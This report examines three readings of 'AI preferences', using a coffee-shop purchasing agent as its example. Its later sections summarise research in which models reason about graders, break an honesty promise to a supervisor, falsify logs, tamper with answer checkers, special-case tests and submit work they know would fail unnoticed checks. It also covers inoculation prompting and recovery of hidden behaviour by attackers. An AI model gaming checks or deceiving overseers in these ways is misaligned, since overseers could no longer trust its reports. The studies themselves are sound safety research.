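# Treating AI systems as agents that respond to incentives: three readings of AI preferences

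## Explaining AI behaviour by beliefs, preferences and incentives

Economists and AI safety researchers often describe AI systems as agents that respond to incentives. In this description, a system has beliefs about its surroundings, prefers some outcomes to others, and acts differently when the consequences of its actions change. The vocabulary comes from rational choice theory, which economists developed for people and firms. Its meaning is disputed when the agent is a language model (a program that produces text and can operate other software through it). A model might really have preferences, or "preference" might only be shorthand for regularities in what it chooses. The word can also refer to a standard of consistency that a capable agent ought to meet.

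The dispute has some practical importance because AI agents have begun to spend money. In June 2026 Visa connected its payment network to ChatGPT so that the chatbot could buy products as well as recommend them. Ortutay and Sweet (2026) report in *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop* that the company promised spending limits, approval steps and lists of approved merchants. Its competitor Mastercard announced agents that buy services for a business, such as a coffee shop that wants an advertising campaign for a launch.

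### One purchase, explained twice

Suppose the coffee shop also needs 2,000 printed cups within ten days and gives its agent a spending limit of 500 dollars. Three suppliers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, send quotes. Ash asks 26 cents a cup, which exceeds the limit even before shipping. Birch asks 20 cents a cup plus 40 dollars for shipping, 440 dollars in all, and has never delivered late. Cedar asks 15 cents a cup plus 60 dollars for shipping, 360 dollars in all, and promises delivery in nine days, though it is sometimes late. The agent orders from Cedar. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives language models purchasing tasks much like this one, and by its rule Cedar is the correct choice because it has the lowest total cost among the suppliers whose quoted delivery time is short enough.

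One way to explain the order is to follow the computation. Software splits the shop's instructions and the quotes into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. The network passes these numbers through many layers, combining them with weights fixed during training, and produces a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The program converts the scores into probabilities, draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the tokens spell out an order to Cedar. A complete account would identify which of the intermediate numbers, called activations, represented the price and which represented the delivery date. Nobody can give a complete account for a large model, but partial ones exist. Researchers on a project listed by MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, found a direction in the activations of Gemma-3-27B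 that predicts which of two tasks the model will choose. When they pushed the activations along that direction, the model's choices changed.

The other explanation leaves out the layers. The agent orders from Cedar because it wants cheap cups that arrive on time and believes Cedar will probably deliver on time. This explanation is much shorter, and it still yields predictions. For example, if Cedar raised its price above Birch's, the agent should switch to Birch.

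The two explanations share a formula at the last step of the computation. At the standard sampling setting, a model with logits z₁, z₂ and so on produces token i with probability exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). In the random utility model, which economists have long used, a person's valuation of an option is a fixed part v plus random noise, and for one common kind of noise the person picks option i with probability exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ). *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) uses this match to interpret a model's logits as measurements of its preferences. But the match alone doesn't show that the model has stable preferences, because it would hold for any scores, including ones that shifted with every rewording of the question. Buchanan and Foster found that the preferences they recovered failed tests of invariance across prompts.

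### The terms, and a calculation

In this report, a preference is a ranking of outcomes or actions that an observer attributes to a system to explain or predict its choices. This definition is deliberately minimal. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) use a similar one in *AI Revealed Preferences*, a stable disposition to choose, to avoid the question of whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. A belief is the probability that an observer takes the system to assign to a state of the world. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In expected utility theory, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

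Say that punctual cups are worth 600 to the shop and late cups 200, and that the agent's utility is this value minus the cost. Birch is certain to be punctual, so ordering from Birch yields 600 − 440 = 160. Cedar yields 240 if it delivers on time and −160 if it is late. An agent that puts the chance of punctual delivery at 0.9 gets

0.9 × 240 + 0.1 × (−160) = 200,

which beats 160, and it orders from Cedar. The break-even belief is 0.8. Below that, Birch is the better choice.

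An incentive is a consequence attached to an action that changes the action's expected utility. Suppose the shop announces that the agent will lose 500 points for a late delivery. If the agent values a point as much as a dollar, Cedar is worth only 0.9 × 240 + 0.1 × (−660) = 150, so the agent orders from Birch. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give the textbook human version. A mine owner cannot see whether a worker makes an effort, and effort raises the chance of a rich find from one third to two thirds. The worker shirks on a fixed wage. A bonus of 100 dollars for a rich find makes effort worthwhile and raises the owner's expected profit from 1,000 to about 1,433 dollars. The spending limit in the cup case is a permission limit, not an incentive, because it rules out Ash whatever the agent wants. The penalty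 has an effect only if lost points enter the agent's utility function, and the arithmetic is no evidence that they do.

A single choice also doesn't reveal the belief and the preference separately. An agent that orders from Birch might doubt Cedar's punctuality, or it might trust Cedar but mind lateness a great deal. The same ambiguity arises in practice with agents that buy things. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run simulated online shops for a year, in a market where roughly a quarter of the suppliers were frauds. The frauds received between 0.12% and 20.11% of order spending, though for most models the share varied a lot between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol lost about 18% of its spending this way and still earned the most of any model. It may have failed to spot the frauds, or it may have accepted some losses in exchange for volume. Better information about suppliers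 would help in the first case and do little in the second.

One remedy is to state the payoffs in the instructions and test whether a single belief explains the rest of the model's behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision under stated payoffs, and several of these were equivalent for an expected-utility maximiser. For example, telling the model to act when the probability exceeds one third is equivalent to telling it that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm. They then inferred one number per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. The predictions ranked outcomes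 correctly 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, and did much worse for weaker ones. This is good evidence for describing models as having beliefs, at least about yes-or-no questions. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because many of the questions supplied them in the instructions.

### Where a model's dispositions come from

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) outlines for economists the stages in which developers build a language model. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. Post-training then adjusts the weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model learns to produce outputs that earn higher predicted scores from human evaluators, and in constitutional AI it learns to produce outputs that better fit a list of written principles. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks with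 rewards they design. A training reward is a score that changes the weights in this way. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model is steered by the developer's system prompt, which is usually hidden, and the user's request. The shop's penalty for late cups belongs to this last stage. It is a deployment incentive, a consequence meant to change what a finished model chooses without changing its weights.

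A prompt can greatly change a model's apparent preferences even when the information about the options stays the same. In *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026), models picked products from pictures of shop shelves. When the prompt did not mention prices, the models could read them almost without error but did not base their choices on them. When the prompt described a shopper on a budget, the models chose each product steadily less often as its price rose. In *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) distinguish a model's inherent preferences from those that a prompt induces, such as "you are a candy-loving baby". They add that the inherent preferences can affect how far the model follows the prompt.

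### The case for staying at the level of behaviour

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) defend the economic vocabulary by analogy with auctions. An auctioneer can raise revenue without a satisfactory understanding of how human brains produce choices. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, a bidder who bids less than the item is worth to her cannot lower the price she pays if she wins, and she risks losing the item. She therefore does best to bid what it is worth to her, and the auctioneer can work this out from what bidders want and know. Bergemann and colleagues propose to treat AI systems in the same way and to design rules for agents whose preferences and abilities the designer does not know.

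The proposal is attractive because the models are opaque. Hadfield and Koh write that the networks contain hundreds of billions of parameters and that how they work is still "largely mysterious". If a full explanation by computation is out of reach, a designer who must decide today what an agent may buy has reason to use a coarser one. But opacity also weakens the analogy. An auctioneer knows that bidders would rather keep their money, and the whole design depends on this. The designer has no comparable knowledge of what a language model prefers. Hadfield and Koh compare a training reward to an incomplete contract, which cannot specify what the developer wants in every circumstance, so even if the model is an optimiser, nobody can be sure what it optimises. They cite a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code, and which later suggested that a user with marital troubles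 hire an assassin. Bergemann and colleagues include this ignorance in their theory as the designer's uncertainty about the agent's preferences.

They also call research on the inner workings of models complementary to their own, and a designer would sometimes need it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies an agent that moves around a simple grid. It estimates the agent's beliefs from the agent's activations and reports, and the agent's preferences from its behaviour, because different failures can look alike from outside but need different repairs.

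### Three readings of "AI preferences"

Bergemann and colleagues call their general view that beliefs and preferences drive behaviour "Humean", after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Hume held that desires set a person's ends and reason only finds the means. In the paper's closing discussion, they offer three interpretations of their Humean view.

On the literal reading, an AI system's preferences are whatever training has reinforced. Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded actions more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely, and the commercial push for systems that can carry out tasks has made models behave more like optimisers. These preferences may be hard to identify, because next-word prediction and several rounds of post-training all contributed to them.

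On the metaphorical reading, which belongs to the revealed-preference tradition in economics, preferences are a compact description of stable choices and need not correspond to any internal mental state. If a model chooses consistently enough, an observer can describe it as if it maximised a utility function. Bergemann and colleagues point to experiments in which models choose fairly consistently, but add that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, so their results hold for a given prompt.

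On the normative reading, preference maximisation is a benchmark for coherent agency. An agent with incoherent preferences is open to a money pump, a sequence of trades that it finds individually acceptable but that together guarantee it a loss. For this reason, Bergemann and colleagues expect strong AI systems that compete in markets to have coherent preferences. One could accept the benchmark and still doubt this forecast.

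The introduction to the same paper offers only the literal and metaphorical readings. It already includes the idea that economic pressure will make AI systems more coherent, but presents it as a reason to expect the metaphorical description to fit better over time.

The literal and metaphorical readings are less distinct than they seem. Smolin and Wilder describe interpretationist philosophers, who hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. On this view, having preferences is nothing more than behaving in a way that those preferences summarise well enough. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work, which is that if it is useful to describe a system as an agent, that is at least good evidence that it is one.

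### The same prediction, different remedies

In the cups example, people who hold any of the three readings can agree that the agent will order from Cedar again if it gets the same quotes tomorrow. Suppose the owner is tired of late deliveries and wants the orders to go to Birch.

If the agent favours Cedar because training reinforced cheap purchases, the direct remedy is to retrain it with a reward that counts punctuality. An announced penalty might also work, but only if training made the agent's choices depend on such announcements.

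Someone who takes the preferences as a summary of past orders can predict how the agent will respond to a change in price or delivery time, provided that the past orders varied in both. They can't predict its response to the penalty until the owner tries it, because some instructions work and others fail. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, fitted utility functions to the purchases of three 2025 models on a mock shopping site and found that a product's place on the page strongly affected whether the models chose it. Prompting the agent to be sensitive to price made it more so, but prompting it to ignore position made no significant difference.

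On the normative reading, the owner can calculate in advance the penalty at which the agent should switch. An agent that maximises expected utility, dislikes losing points as much as the calculation assumed and gives Cedar a 0.9 probability of being on time should switch to Birch once the penalty exceeds 400. If the owner sets the penalty at 500 and the agent still sends orders to Cedar, then it is not coherent, trusts Cedar more than she supposed, or does not care about the points.

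## Preferences as what training has reinforced

In their introduction, Bergemann and colleagues put the literal reading more simply, saying that an AI system's preferences are its rewards. That differs from saying that its preferences are whatever training has reinforced. Suppose the developer of the coffee shop's agent rewarded it in training for every practice purchase, and rewarded it more the less it spent. If preferences are rewards, the finished agent wants to earn that reward. If they are what training reinforced, the agent has whatever habits of choosing the reward happened to strengthen, such as taking the lowest quote, and it may have no interest in the reward itself.

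### One step of training

Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the weights so that actions become more likely after a high reward. The smallest possible case has two actions. An agent chooses between Cedar and Birch with a logit of 0 for each, so each has a probability of 0.5. It picks Cedar and gets a reward of 1. The basic policy-gradient rule, called REINFORCE, raises the logit of the chosen action by

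learning rate × reward × (1 − the action's probability)

and lowers the logit of the other action by the learning rate times the reward times that other action's probability. At a learning rate of 1, the logits become 0.5 and −0.5. Cedar's probability rises to exp(0.5) / (exp(0.5) + exp(−0.5)), or about 0.73. If the agent picks Cedar again and earns the same reward, the probability rises to about 0.82. A reward of 0 changes nothing.

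The reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier. It isn't one of the agent's inputs, and after the step, all that remains of it is the change in the logits. The trained agent orders from Cedar more often, but it doesn't have to represent the reward or try to obtain it.

The reward isn't a utility function either. Suppose Birch would also have earned 1. Equal utilities would make an agent indifferent between the two, but this step leaves the agent favouring Cedar, just because it happened to try Cedar first. Developers often subtract the average reward before they update the weights, which would cancel the effect in this case, but they can still reward only the actions the agent tries.

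### Several goals behind one record of rewards

A language model computes its logits from the same weights for every prompt, with no separate setting for each supplier, so a reward in one situation also changes behaviour in others. How behaviour changes there depends on which features of the rewarded situation the model's choice relied on, and the same rewards may be consistent with several possible features.

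The standard example is an agent playing a simple video game, which Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues wrote about in 2022. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recount that the agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through the level. During training, running right also led to the coin. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, where a system outside training competently pursues a goal that its designers didn't intend. This happened even though the reward was correctly given for collecting coins.

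A small extension of the Cedar calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent's logit for a supplier is a if the supplier is the cheapest, plus b if it is at the top of the list, and both weights start at 0. In training, Cedar is always both the cheapest and at the top. After one rewarded order, a and b both rise to 0.5, and Cedar's probability is again 0.73. If Cedar then moves to the bottom of the list and Birch to the top, each has a logit of 0.5, so the agent picks between them at random.

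The outcome changes if the network represents position more strongly than price, say as a 2 instead of a 1. The same reward then raises a to 0.5 and b to 1, and an agent that finds Cedar at the bottom of the list orders from it with a probability of only 0.18. Both versions of the agent received the same reward for the same order, but their networks represented the options differently before the reward arrived, and no record of rewards would show that difference. The strong effect of page position that Allouah and colleagues measured in shopping agents might have a similar origin, though purchases alone can't show it.

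### The dispute over the score itself

The score also always accompanies successful behaviour in training, so an agent might come to pursue the score itself. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that agents trained by policy-gradient methods generally won't. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. By this definition, an agent can collect a lot of reward without being a reward optimiser.

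The argument starts from the premise that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. When someone eats pizza with friends, the taste strengthens the thoughts that came before the bite, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby. The taste strengthens a desire for reward only if the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be.

Turner then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing rubbish and bins while it works, so the button strengthens the routines that process them. The wall of the room might also be blue every time, and Turner sees no more reason to expect the robot to think about reward early in training than to think about blue walls.

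If the robot later learns what the button does, it will decide whether to press it based on the dispositions it already has, which concern rubbish. Pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor, so the robot has a reason not to press it. Turner concludes that reward is unlikely to become an agent's main goal, though he expects intelligent agents to have some weaker desires for it.

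Turner also answers two arguments that trained agents will pursue reward. The first is that some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will end up with the policy that earns the most reward. But these theorems assume an agent that explores everything, and a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. The second is that training selects for agents that get high reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce creatures that aim at it. Selection for reward is also equally strong selection for whatever goes along with reward, such as reaching the coin. The selection argument therefore can't establish that agents will pursue reward. It can't rule this out either, because if training doesn't distinguish reward from the things that go along with it, it doesn't penalise pursuing reward.

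When applied to language models, the argument is weakest in its claim about early thoughts. A robot trained from scratch may have no concept of reward, but a language model has read about rewards, tests and graders in pretraining, so it can reason about them from the start of reinforcement learning, and a high score can strengthen that reasoning. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed what pretraining changes. He also conceded that training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward on every task, but each task-specific habit only on its own task. Højmark and colleagues similarly think more reinforcement learning will make models more likely to discover the strategy of working out what the grader rewards, because it scores well in many environments.

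### Models that reason about their graders

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 provides direct evidence on this. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training contained no alignment tasks. Metagaming in the broader sense also rose on hard engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one environment metagaming rose while reasoning length stayed about the same. The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often as training progressed.

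However, a model can think about its grader without acting on those thoughts. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that successful reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend) stayed very rare throughout this stretch of training. In a scenario where the model could give a safety board a false copy of its survey answers, it did so about as often at the end as at the start, even though it reasoned much more about what the environment rewarded.

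Højmark and colleagues therefore measured whether beliefs about the grader change what a model does. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader favours a certain style of code and users favour the alternative. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. Neither set describes how AI models behave, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. Højmark and colleagues call the model reward-seeking to the extent that the two copies then write different code, each in the style its own grader favours.

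The researchers set two parties against each other because a simpler version failed. When the documents described only one party, models inferred that the others agreed with it. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law. With opposed parties, the method correctly identified which party each of three models had been trained to please, at least on short Python tasks.

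They applied it to saved copies of o3 from the same kind of training run. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but could complete the task only by breaking that promise. A late copy broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% when they described a grader that rewarded honesty. For an early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average effect of the grader's preferences also grew during training, though by varying amounts, while the comparisons that left out the grader changed relatively little. In a separate experiment with the open model gpt-oss-120b, training it to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

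These effects are large enough to make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning leaves a language model indifferent to its grader. But the copies of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model that OpenAI released, and the researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The two o3 investigations also share authors, so they don't independently confirm each other.

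The results also don't quite contradict Turner. Breaking the promise completed the task, so the late copy didn't choose reward over completion. One transcript comes closer to his definition. A user asked for an odd number, and the late copy disregarded the user after seeing data indicating that a grader rewarded even ones. Højmark and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this transcript. Their measure doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid modification. Even a model that valued the score for its own sake would have acquired this disposition because training reinforced it. The claim that preferences are rewards would be true of that model because of its particular training, and false of other models.

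### The same behaviour, learned under a different prompt

What a reward strengthens also depends on the instructions the model had at the time. Inoculation prompting uses this when a developer expects some of the training to teach bad behaviour. The developer explicitly requests that behaviour in the training prompt, then removes the request at deployment, and the behaviour mostly disappears.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested this in reinforcement learning. Its models had to reach a target number by doing arithmetic with given numbers, but they could also tamper with the file that checked the answer. During training, the prompt included a sentence that hinted at this loophole, and two Qwen models exploited the loophole nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed the sentence, the same models almost never did. The models had learned to cheat when that sentence was present, so it is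 too simple to say that reward gave them a general preference for cheating.

The content of the instruction seems to matter. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B on programming solutions that all cheated. When the training prompts asked for the cheating, the model cheated less afterwards and wrote more correct solutions than when it was trained without such prompts. With two of the four prompts, it did better than before the training, presumably because it learned coding syntax and instruction-following from the same examples. Four instructions unrelated to cheating worked much less well. The model learned by imitating examples, not from rewards, so this result supports that of *Countdown-Code* only by analogy.

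In the best-known application, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking in Anthropic's production training. Højmark and colleagues cite this work for the finding that training on open reward hacking makes models misbehave on unrelated prompts too, and for the use of inoculation prompts as a partial remedy. One explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns to treat the grader's approval as separate from the task. If the instructions permit the cheating, approval and the task conflict less, so the model has less opportunity to learn this. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the same evaluations on o3 during its training and found no misaligned behaviour. This is at least compatible with the explanation, because o3 rarely succeeded at hacking there.

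Inoculation doesn't remove what the model has learned. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on reckless advice about extreme sports under a prompt that asked for such advice. When a user later typed the same prompt, a Qwen model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 32% of the time. Replacing the English prompt with an invented token that users can't type cut the rate to 0.1%. Yet attackers with access to the model's weights could find strings of text that brought back much of the behaviour in one of the three models and some of it in another. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method only hides the behaviour. The new token also failed for sycophancy and harassment, so the method doesn't work for every trait.

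### Why models cheat on tasks

Trained models do cheat, which could be a sign of what training rewarded. In *Why do models task game?*, Singh, Nanda and Rajamanoharan (2026) looked for the causes, mainly in DeepSeek v4 Pro, by changing one feature of a situation at a time. In one environment, the model had to speed up a chart program to under 150 milliseconds without changing the picture, and submit the work only if it succeeded. The automatic test was broken. In one run, the model met the time limit by changing the picture, noted in its reasoning that nothing would check for this, and submitted the work.

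The researchers restarted this run many times from a point just before the decision. The cheating disappeared when a message announced that the test was working again, but hardly changed when the message announced that the test was still out of order. So the model's choice depended on whether it expected the cheat to be caught. Such runs were rare (2 of 77), and the researchers claim only that this cause exists.

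A similar run had a different cause. The computer was overloaded, and the timings varied but never fell below 150 milliseconds. The model reasoned that its program would surely pass on a less busy machine, and it submitted the work in 73 of 96 restarts. With the test working again, it did so in 55 of 57, so fear of detection clearly wasn't holding this behaviour back. A table of results would count both runs as cheating, and a forecast based on that table would be wrong for one of them.

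Another experiment bears on whether the model wants the score. The model had to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but one of the six tests wrongly required that 7 not be prime. It could read the script that recorded its reward. An honest solution earned 5/6 if the script gave partial credit and 0 if it didn't, while cheating by special-casing 7 earned 1 either way. An agent that cared only about the score would cheat under both rules. According to Singh and colleagues, the model cheated more than ten times as often when credit was all or nothing. This fits an agent that weighs the score against something else, such as its instructions, or one that mainly tries to avoid total failure. The researchers speculate that the model cheats more when it finds the grading unfair.

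In other cases, it is hard to identify a score the models could have been pursuing. DeepSeek v4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash often continued speeding up the chart program after being told that nobody would keep the work and that nothing more was needed. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that the models are drawn to finishing problems. It could also be a habit that training strengthened because finishing was usually rewarded, much like running to the right. DeepSeek's stated motives do little to settle the question. While working on the prime-number task, it repeatedly wrote that it wanted to pass, but when the researchers made it continue without such a sentence, the rate of cheating fell by only about 5 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Across 20 models, those that reasoned most about the purpose of a test didn't cheat noticeably more.

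A follow-up, *Separating cheating and aversion in task gaming*, found that making a task seem harder led a model to give up sooner but not to cheat more. Telling the model about partial credit turned many abandoned runs into real attempts, again without more cheating. These results are not what one might expect if a single drive to look successful produced both giving up and cheating.

Inferring how a model was trained from the fact that it cheats is also risky. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* objects that people use "reward hacking" both for cheating by a finished model and for the exploitation of a faulty reward during training, and then assume that such exploitation must have caused the cheating. It speculates that a developer could produce more cheating by training a model to be eager to satisfy people, in conversations that offer no opportunity to cheat. If so, a designer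 who looked for a faulty reward behind that model's cheating wouldn't find one.

### What a training history can predict

The claim that preferences are whatever training reinforced is consistent with all of this evidence, partly because it predicts so little. Its one fairly firm prediction is that when situations and prompts resemble those in training, a model will keep doing what earned reward, sometimes even when there is no longer any point. This prediction is useful for routine purchases.

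A model's reward record suggests several things it may have learned. To find out which of them guides its behavior in circumstances unlike training, someone has to construct cases in which these candidates predict different behavior. Research on how models represent value internally might shorten the list of candidates, but more training may not. After o3's safety training, the share of runs in which it falsified logs in one test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and visible metagaming in that test fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to be honest, or it may have learned what the graders want and stopped writing about the graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on how to tell these apart. The difference would show where there is no grader, because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that tracks approval would have no approval to track there.

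The coffee shop's owner has the same problem on a smaller scale. She may know that the developer's training reward went up as the agent spent less, but she can't tell from this how the agent will shop. Suppose a new supplier, Dogwood, quotes 10 cents a cup and mentions a 250-dollar shipping charge only on the second page, for a total of 450 dollars. An agent that learned to minimise the total cost stays with Cedar at 360 dollars. One that learned to take the lowest quoted price orders from Dogwood. One that learned to satisfy graders may read the second page only if it expects someone to check. If the practice quotes never hid a charge, all three could have earned the same rewards in training. She can find out more with a test order, as long as the agent doesn't recognise it as a test.

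## Preferences as internal states of the model

Training gave the coffee shop's agent some disposition, such as taking the lowest quoted price. On a stronger version of the literal reading, the trained agent also has internal states that combine with beliefs to produce action, as desires do in people. For example, the shop's owner walks to the bank because she wants cash and believes the bank is open. If she learned that it was closed, she would still want cash and would go to a cash machine instead. Whether a language model has similar states depends both on how models work and on what a desire is, which philosophers disagree about.

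### Three accounts of desire

On the representational account, which philosophers associate with Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, a desire is an internal state that represents an outcome and has the right effects on behaviour. For the shop's agent to want cheap cups, something in its activations would have to represent a low total cost and push the agent towards whichever order it believes will achieve it. Representing the cost isn't enough, since a bookkeeper can do that without caring about the bill. The Decoder reports that the philosopher David Chalmers draws a related distinction between finding a concept such as "bridge" inside an AI system and finding an attitude such as "I want to win".

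The dispositional account doesn't require anything in particular inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition, by which to desire an outcome is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. By this definition, the agent wants cheap cups if it would order from whichever suitable supplier it believed to be cheapest, and would do so fairly reliably when the quotes, the wording and the layout of the page change. An agent that stops choosing Cedar because Cedar has moved down the page either lacks this desire or has another one that interferes with it.

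Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever desires best explain what it does. Dennett calls their method the intentional stance. An observer works out what a rational system in that situation should believe and want, and expects the system to act accordingly. Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how an interpreter could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and language, a task known as radical interpretation. Both relied on a principle of charity. In Davidson's version, the interpreter assumes that the stranger's beliefs are mostly true and begins with plain matters, such as whether it is raining. In Lewis's, she also attributes to the stranger the mistakes she would have made with the same evidence and training. On the interpretationist view, a language model has desires if its behaviour is complex and orderly enough for beliefs and desires to explain it better than the alternatives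 do.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider a table that stores a model's response to every possible prompt. The table would behave exactly as the model does, so an interpretationist who looked only at behaviour would have to attribute the same desires to it, whereas a representationalist would find nothing inside it that stood for a desired outcome. Nobody could build this table, but a chess program can be a milder case. It may often play a particular kind of attack because the attack keeps scoring well in its search. An opponent can exploit this pattern even if no component of the program represents attacks of that kind.

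Interpretationism belongs with the literal reading, even though all its evidence is behaviour, because it is a theory of what desires are, in people as well as in AI systems. On this theory, the owner wants cheap cups because attributing that desire to her, along with suitable beliefs, makes the best sense of what she does. An agent that met the same standard would want cheap cups in the same sense. An economist who fits a utility function to the agent's orders has not claimed that the agent wants anything, and could consistently deny that it does.

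### Finding beliefs inside a model

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is quite strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leave open whether they have desires. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without any description of the board. The researchers then trained probes, which are separate programs that predict some fact from a model's activations. The probes recovered the contents of the 64 squares with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations to correspond to a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit that board. The activations therefore carried information about the board, and the model used it. Othello-GPT had learned to produce legal moves, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it wanted to win.

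The usual way to find out what a person believes is to pay her for accuracy. Under the Brier score, for example, someone who reports a probability x for an event receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If she thinks Cedar has a 0.9 chance of being on time, she earns 0.91 dollars on average by reporting 0.9 and 0.90 dollars by reporting 1, so she does best to be honest. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this doesn't work for a language model, which can't receive the money and might not care about it if it could. Payment reveals a person's beliefs only if the experimenter already knows something about her desires.

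They propose to look inside the model instead, and set four conditions, each a matter of degree, for calling an internal state belief-like. It should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer. It should be coherent, so that rewording a sentence doesn't change the belief and a high probability for a claim goes with a low probability for its denial. It should be uniform, so that the same decoding method works for claims about cities as well as claims about numbers. Finally, the model should use it in producing its output.

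Accuracy alone isn't enough, as one failed attempt shows. Other researchers had trained probes that told true statements from false ones with more than 80% accuracy, but their data contained no negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%. The probes had detected something that coincided with truth in the original data.

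These conditions fit desires less well than beliefs. Use and uniformity still mostly apply, since a desire to save money should affect the agent's orders and show up in the same way when the agent buys flights. But accuracy has no real counterpart, because no fact determines what the agent should want in the way that geography determines where Paris is. Researchers who think they have found a representation of desire have to check it against what the model chooses, so even the internal evidence depends on behaviour.

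### Steering a model's choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of representation, which they call evaluative, in Gemma-3-27B and the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. For example, representing an ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is descriptive.

The researchers offered each model pairs of tasks and had it choose which one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included everyday requests, maths problems and requests for harmful content. They then gave each task the utility that made the observed choices most likely, and trained a probe to predict these utilities from the model's activations at the end of the request. The probe used the formula

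predicted utility = w · x + b,

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which Gilg and colleagues call the preference vector.

On tasks that the probe hadn't seen, its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers held out a whole topic, such as maths, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A probe could predict fairly well from a task's subject alone if the model chose some subjects more often than others. For comparison, the researchers trained a second probe on a separate program that encodes only the content of a text, and this probe predicted less well.

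The researchers also kept the tasks the same and changed the prompt. Telling the model that it adored or hated cheese changed how often it chose tasks about cheese, and the changes in the probe's scores correlated with the changes in behaviour at about 0.95. The correlation was still 0.88 when the prompt gave the model reasons both to choose and to avoid the same task, for example by describing a character who loves cheese and finds maths tedious, then offering a maths problem about cheese.

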